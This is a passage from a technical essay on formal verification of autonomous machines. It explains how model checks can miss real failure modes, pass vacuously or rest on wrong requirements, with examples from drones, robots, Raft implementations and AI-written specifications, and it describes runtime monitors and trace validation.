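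The model may also have runs that the real machine doesn't. Suppose the real drone's link can fail only when a voltage drop disables the radio and the navigation unit together. The checker would still report the run in which the link fails first and navigation later. Engineers would spend time investigating this false alarm, but it would endanger nobody.

Leaving out of the model a run that the real machine can take is worse, because a faulty controller can then pass the check. The drone's faulty controller passed when the model allowed only one permanent failure, because the dangerous run needs two. A single missing run invalidates the proof for the real machine, even if that machine happens to be safe.

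| What the model contains | If the check passes | If the checker finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Every real run, and perhaps others | the machine is safe in this respect | it may be a false alarm |
| Only real runs, but not all of them | a danger may remain | the danger is real |
| Some real runs and some others | a danger may remain | it may be a false alarm |

Most models of a real machine include some runs the machine can't produce and leave out some it can. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) points out that checking a component in a more general environment than it will work in can produce spurious failures. Engineers get rid of these by adding assumptions about the environment, which they rarely document in full. Each assumption removes runs from the model, and the guarantee is lost if the real machine can produce any of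 them.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on the control, verification and monitoring of machines run by software. They gave each assumption one or more labels. More than half of the labels concerned the mathematical model itself. Sensing and perception together made up 8.5%, and failures and attacks made up less than 6%. They conclude that most of this research concerns normal operation and much less of it covers what happens after a failure.

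The argument also assumes that the checker is correct. In *Who checks the model checkers?*, Konnov (2026) generated about 20 million small TLA+ models and compared different checkers' verdicts on them. The project found 110 problems, including 22 kinds of wrong verdict. One error made the checker Apalache drop some starting states, so it missed violations that began there. Running a second, independently written checker is a precaution that takes little effort.

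### What liveness properties need

A machine breaks a safety property within a finite number of steps, so a passed safety check holds for the real machine if every finite stretch of its operation matches the beginning of some run of the model. A liveness property depends on the whole run. Suppose a rover's computer freezes and its wheels stop. Everything up to that moment matches the model, but the modelled rover always takes another step and the real one doesn't, so a proof that the rover eventually reaches its destination doesn't apply. The engineer has to include freezing in the model or assume that the real machine keeps going.

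Over-approximation also brings back the difficulty that Wayne found, since a machine may never recover if failures can keep returning for ever. Engineers therefore weaken the requirement. Bhandari (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing*, gives an example from databases that run on several computers: every request eventually gets a response, provided enough of the computers are online. For a machine with transient failures, the requirement might read

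◊□ (no subsystem is failed) → ◊ recovered

or in words, if from some moment on nothing is failed, the machine recovers sooner or later. This is now a claim about real failures as well as about the software, and no real machine stops failing for good. A more useful version has a deadline, such as "if every subsystem works for ten seconds, the machine has recovered by the end of them". That is a safety property, so it carries over under the inclusion condition, and engineers can look for violations in the machine's logs.

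For some requirements, a pass on an over-approximate model doesn't guarantee that the real machine passes. Ezekiel and Lomuscio's weaker recovery requirement is met if, after each injected failure, the machine recovers in at least one possible future. An over-approximation can include a recovery that the real machine can't make, so the model can pass when the real machine would fail.

### Failures missing from the model

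The easiest way to break the inclusion condition is to forget a failure mode. For example, researchers have proved the correctness of Raft, a method for keeping identical copies of data on several computers even if some of them fail. But Antithesis, a company that tests software under injected failures, reports bugs in every major implementation of Raft it has tested. According to Antithesis' *finding bugs in raft implementations*, the TLA+ specification covers the core of the method but leaves out corrupted network packets and the replacement of one computer by another. The tests that found the bugs were simple enough for a junior engineer to write in less than a day.

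Machines also develop new failure modes as they age. Fisher, Collins and colleagues observe in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* that certification often assumes engineers can list every hazard beforehand and that the list stays the same for the machine's whole life. They describe a sensor that should report 20 times a second. Software can easily detect a drop to ten, but a sensor that loses its calibration reports wrong values at the right rate, which is much harder to detect. Software that can't cope with lost calibration would still pass a check against a model in which sensors can only slow down or go silent. The xSAP failure mode that allows any output at every step would include both problems, but it would cause more false alarms.

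Failures with a common cause are a less obvious gap in the model. Giving each subsystem its own failure variable usually covers them, but not if the model limits the number of failures. Suppose engineers add a second navigation unit to the drone and check that the drone survives any one failure. If both units draw power from the same battery, one voltage drop can disable them together, and the model has no run in which that happens.

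A backup can fail for the same reason as the unit it backs up. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, had two units for measuring its motion, and both ran the same program. The same arithmetic error shut down both within a fraction of a second of each other, and the rocket was lost. In a model that allowed only one unit to fail, the other would have taken over.

### Continuous motion cut into steps

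If a model advances in one-second steps, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can be ten metres before a crossing point in one state and ten metres past it in the next. A checker that compares positions in each state would miss a collision with a vehicle standing at the crossing point. BMW's model could hide timing errors in a similar way because it advanced all its control units at the same instant.

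The modeller can restore the inclusion condition by treating all the ground the car covers in a step as occupied. The cost is more false alarms, and it can be large. Peper and colleagues simulated an agent that has to reach a waypoint without hitting either of two walls, using a noisy estimate of where the waypoint is. They divided the area into square tiles, and their model treated all positions in a tile as the same. Only the size of the tiles changed between these checks:

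| Width of a tile | Guaranteed probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3.6% |
| 0.8 | 6.7% |
| 0.75 | 69.5% |
| 0.5 | 99.98% |

An engineer who saw only the first figure might reject a good controller. The agent succeeded in every simulated run under the conditions that Peper and colleagues modeled.

Another way to assess a coarse model is to compare it with a detailed one. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle to Inform and Validate* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulation of a small drone that searches a laboratory for three objects and carries them to a drop site, with failures occurring at random. The simulation included the drone's flight dynamics and camera. The simulated mission times and failure probabilities fell within the bounds that PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, calculated from a much simpler model of the same mission. This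 gives some support to the simpler model's probability estimates, but it can't establish the inclusion condition, because two models can have the same averages even if one lacks a rare and dangerous run.

### A requirement that misses the danger

A dangerous machine can pass a check if the property is wrong, even when the model includes every real run. Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, checked a delivery robot for "passive safety", which means no collision can occur while the robot is moving. A robot that stops in front of an oncoming trolley meets this requirement even if the trolley hits it. That may be reasonable in a hospital corridor, where people can walk around the robot, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway would also be passively safe, even though other cars could hit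 it.

A stricter version, "passive friendly safety", also requires the robot to leave others enough room to avoid it. Model checking can't determine which version a system needs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write in *The proof is in the spec* that "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result". They expect this to matter more as AI makes proofs easier to produce, because the hardest part of the work will then be choosing the model, the assumptions and the property.

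The drone's requirement has such a gap. A drone without navigation must start landing at the next step, but the requirement doesn't restrict where it lands, so a drone that comes down on a railway line still passes the check.

### Perception that errs when nothing has failed

Many machines use a neural network to turn camera images or laser scans into an estimate of where things are. The network can be wrong about an unusual image while the camera, the computer and the program all work as specified. A model that assumes perception is perfect unless something breaks leaves these runs out, because no failure variable changes in them.

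The modeller needs to limit the error in the estimate. If the estimate could take any value at every step, the model would satisfy the inclusion condition, but hardly any controller could pass, since the modelled network might never detect an obstacle. The network and the physics of its surroundings are too complicated for researchers to derive a limit from them, so they estimate one from recorded data.

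Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, model the network's output as

yₖ = g(xₖ) + vₖ

where xₖ is the machine's true state at step k, g(xₖ) is the quantity the network should report, such as the distance to a wall, and vₖ is the error. To limit the error, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that in its simplest form works like this:

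1. Record N errors and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose α, the acceptable probability that a new error exceeds the limit.
3. Take the error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit.

With 99 recorded errors and α = 5%, the limit is the 95th smallest error. But a run has many steps, and the limit should hold at all of them. The simplest solution is to divide α by the number of steps. For 100 steps, this gives 0.05% per step, which requires at least 1,999 recorded runs. With exactly 1,999 runs, the limit at each step is the largest error recorded there. Such limits are so wide that the checker can prove very little.

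Geng and colleagues used narrower limits on error by setting them separately for different regions of the machine's state. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed, so errors are larger than at low speed. They then calculated every position the machine could reach if the errors stayed within these limits. They applied this to a simulated car that uses a camera to climb a hill, and to a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers by laser. In both cases, the calculated sets of positions were much smaller than with limits that depended only on time.

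The guarantee is now probabilistic. With α = 5%, a new run has at least a 95% probability of staying within the calculated positions. This holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded runs, so data from dry roads gives no guarantee for driving in snow.

Peper and colleagues tried to measure how far new conditions depart from the old ones. From recorded data, they built a model in which each probability of a perception error is a range. They then collected data in a new environment and calculated their confidence that the true probabilities there still lay within those ranges. In four trials under the original conditions, the confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten environments where a constant error shifted the waypoint estimates, the confidence was zero, and the agent's success rate had fallen to between 2.5% and 50.5%.

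The method separated the good cases from the bad ones perfectly, but the cases were easy to separate. Peper and colleagues left out environments with smaller shifts because they couldn't be sure which group these belonged to, and in practice an engineer would need the most help with those environments. The confidence is also the median over all tiles, so the model could fit much worse in up to half of them.

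A change to the control software can also make old data on perception errors unrepresentative, because a cautious controller takes the machine through different situations than a fast one. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), which studies a "shield" component that blocks unsafe actions, estimates the errors separately for each true state of the machine, because those error rates don't depend on how often the machine gets into that state. The paper acknowledges that a shield's guarantee needs an accurate model of perception errors, but a model learned from limited data will never match real operation exactly.

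*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) instead builds a separate small model of the network's errors for each environment condition, from data recorded in that condition. It then bounds the probability of an error when the conditions change in any order. The method has been tried on a system that guides aircraft along taxiways and on a simulated racing car. The analysis still doesn't cover conditions without recorded data, much as a model check doesn't cover a failure mode that nobody has listed.

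### Empty passes

A check can also pass because the model has too few runs left to break the property. Suppose one engineer adds the assumption that whenever the drone's link has failed, the radio has no power. Another adds that the radio always has power, because the battery can't fail in this model. Each assumption looks harmless, but together they rule out every state in which the link has failed. The drone now has only three reachable states:

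- Fly, with nothing failed;
- Fly, with navigation failed;
- Land, with navigation failed.

The faulty controller passes because its error appears only after the link has failed. If the contradiction affects the starting conditions, the model has no states, so every safety property passes, even the claim that one equals two.

Specialists call such a pass vacuous. A pass can also be vacuous without a contradiction, when the requirement begins with a condition that is never true in the model. For example, "if the link fails, the drone returns" passes in a model whose link can't fail. *Analysing Sanity of Requirements for Avionics Systems (Preliminary Version)* (2015) explains that model checking isn't designed to determine why a property holds, so the ordinary verdict doesn't show whether a pass is vacuous.

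Empty, or vacuous, passes are common in new models. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of the specifications for a new hardware design pass vacuously in the first checks. In their experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. *Bounded Loops* (2026) reports that commercial model checkers now routinely test for vacuous passes.

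Proofs written by AI can be empty for the same reason. Tolmach and Klaus describe a program that translates mathematical statements into the proof language Lean. When given the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45), the program added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumptions contradict each other and Lean accepts a proof of the false claim.

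Engineers can test for empty passes by having the checker try to prove, for each failure, that it never happens. For the drone's link, the property is AG (link = working). In a sound model this check should fail and produce a counterexample in which the link breaks. If it passes, something in the model is preventing the link from breaking.

A check can reach a failure without testing the software's response, because the run may stop there. Suppose one assumption is that a failed link never recovers, and another is that it always recovers at the next step. The checker can reach "Fly, link failed", but no next state satisfies both assumptions. The model has six reachable states, and every run in which the link fails ends immediately, before the software can respond, so the faulty controller passes again. Engineers therefore also need to check that every reachable state has a successor.

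A more general test is to insert a known error and see whether the checker finds it. For the repaired drone, an engineer would put back the row of the control table that ignores navigation in Return. If the check still passes, the first pass was no evidence that the repair worked. Steiner and colleagues ran this kind of test on their start-up procedure by removing its protective mechanisms one by one. Engineers can go further and let the control software choose any mode at any step. If the property still holds, the environment alone guarantees it, so the check has shown nothing about the software.

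These tests can't find a failure mode that is missing from the model, since engineers can only ask about failures that are in it. Inserted errors also tend to resemble errors engineers already know about.

### Monitors

If engineers can't be sure beforehand that the model includes every real run, they can have the machine check the model's assumptions while it works. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) recommends choosing assumptions that the machine can check quickly and that are as weak as possible while still guaranteeing the requirement, so that they hold in many situations. Ferrando and colleagues, whose work appears in the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, built monitors that do this checking and flag when an earlier verification has become invalid.

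Aniculaesei and colleagues tested a monitor on their delivery robot in simulation. The robot drives down a lane while an obstacle comes towards it. They had used the model checker UPPAAL to prove that the robot always stops in time, assuming that obstacles never move faster than the robot expects. In the simulated tests, the expected maximum was 0.2 metres per second. The robot brakes when the obstacle is closer than

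d = robot's braking distance + obstacle's maximum speed × robot's braking time + safety margin

The monitor measures the speed of any obstacle within a certain radius and makes the robot brake at once if the speed exceeds the assumed maximum.

The robot still had some collisions when the obstacle was too fast, even with a large radius, and others when the radius was too small, even though the obstacle kept to the assumed speed. With a well-chosen radius, the robot had fewer collisions and was safe in more situations than the original proof covered.

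Detection can come too late, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and takes two seconds to stop. The formula allows one metre for the robot, 0.4 metres for the obstacle and a margin of 0.1 metres, so a radius of 1.5 metres is enough. If the obstacle moves at 0.6 metres per second, it covers 1.2 metres in those two seconds, and the radius would need to be 2.3 metres. The monitor correctly detects at 1.5 metres that the assumption is false, but the robot is still moving when they collide.

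A monitor therefore needs to detect a problem early enough, and the machine needs a safe response. Braking counted as safe for this robot because the property covered only collisions while the robot was moving, but an aircraft can't just stop. The monitor also depends on sensors, often the same ones the rest of the machine uses. If the camera misses an obstacle, the monitor can't measure the obstacle's speed. A check of the agent's beliefs would miss this error too, because it covers only what the agent does with its information.

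Some assumptions are too complicated to monitor as a whole. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) splits them into smaller, easier-to-monitor assumptions, then combines the confidence in each. It also requires assumptions to be relevant to safety, meaning that the machine is likely to be in danger when one fails. Otherwise the machine would keep stopping for no good reason.

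Fisher, Collins and colleagues propose building such checks into the machine's whole design. Their "self-certifying" machine has a self model, which describes how each of its parts should behave, and a safety model, which lists the limits and assumptions under which regulators certified it. The decision-making agent compares both models with what is happening. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10, the agent might ignore it, rely on other sensors, change the mission or notify an operator.

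The machine detects that it has left the certified limits, or is about to, and tries to keep the problem from getting worse. It doesn't certify itself again after a change, although the design's name suggests that it does. Fisher, Collins and colleagues explicitly leave open how to bring it back within the limits. Their safety model comes from the original certification, so it may omit hazards that the certifiers overlooked.

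### Comparing recorded runs with the model

In trace validation, engineers record what the real system does and check whether the model permits it. The software writes a log entry at each important step. A program translates the entries into states of the model, and the model checker looks for a run of the model that matches them. If no run matches, either the software has a bug or the model omits something that really happens.

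Comparing a model with the real system is more important when an AI wrote the model. Tolmach and Klaus report that a language model, asked for a TLA+ model of the Raft code in etcd, an open-source database, returned essentially the specification from the original Raft paper. That specification passed every check but bore little resemblance to etcd's code. In the SysMoBench tests, models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

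Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) shows how much comparing a model with the real program can improve the model. The company had Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5.2 write TLA+ models of etcd's and HashiCorp's widely used Raft programs. People chose which features to include and reviewed the safety properties. The team then alternated between model checking, testing the real programs under injected failures, and attempting proofs. Each exposed bugs in the programs or gaps in the models. The team continued until it had proved the main safety properties and every recorded test run matched the model.

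The proofs cover runs of any length, but the evidence that the programs match the models comes from the runs the team recorded. *Trace Validation* calls this method "not exhaustive" because it covers only some of the system's possible executions. If 3,000 randomly chosen runs all match, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in 1,000 departs from the model, as long as future runs resemble the recorded ones.

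Recording can continue after the software goes into use. Couvrat's *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (2026) describes a system at the software company Datadog that constantly compares the behaviour of running services with their TLA+ specifications. The system found a subtle bug that ordinary testing had missed. But Helwer warns in *The changing role of finite-state model checking* (2026) that the logs need a lot of processing, and that it is surprisingly hard to decide when the software should write an entry.

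Nearly all ordinary logs record the machine operating with nothing broken, so they contain little information about what happens after two or three failures, which is mainly what the check is about. Antithesis could easily inject thousands of failures into software. A team with a real submarine or aircraft can disconnect a sensor or cut a radio link, but it can't try every combination on the vehicle, and some failures would destroy it. The team has to test many failures in a simulator, and those recorded runs show only that the model matches the simulator.
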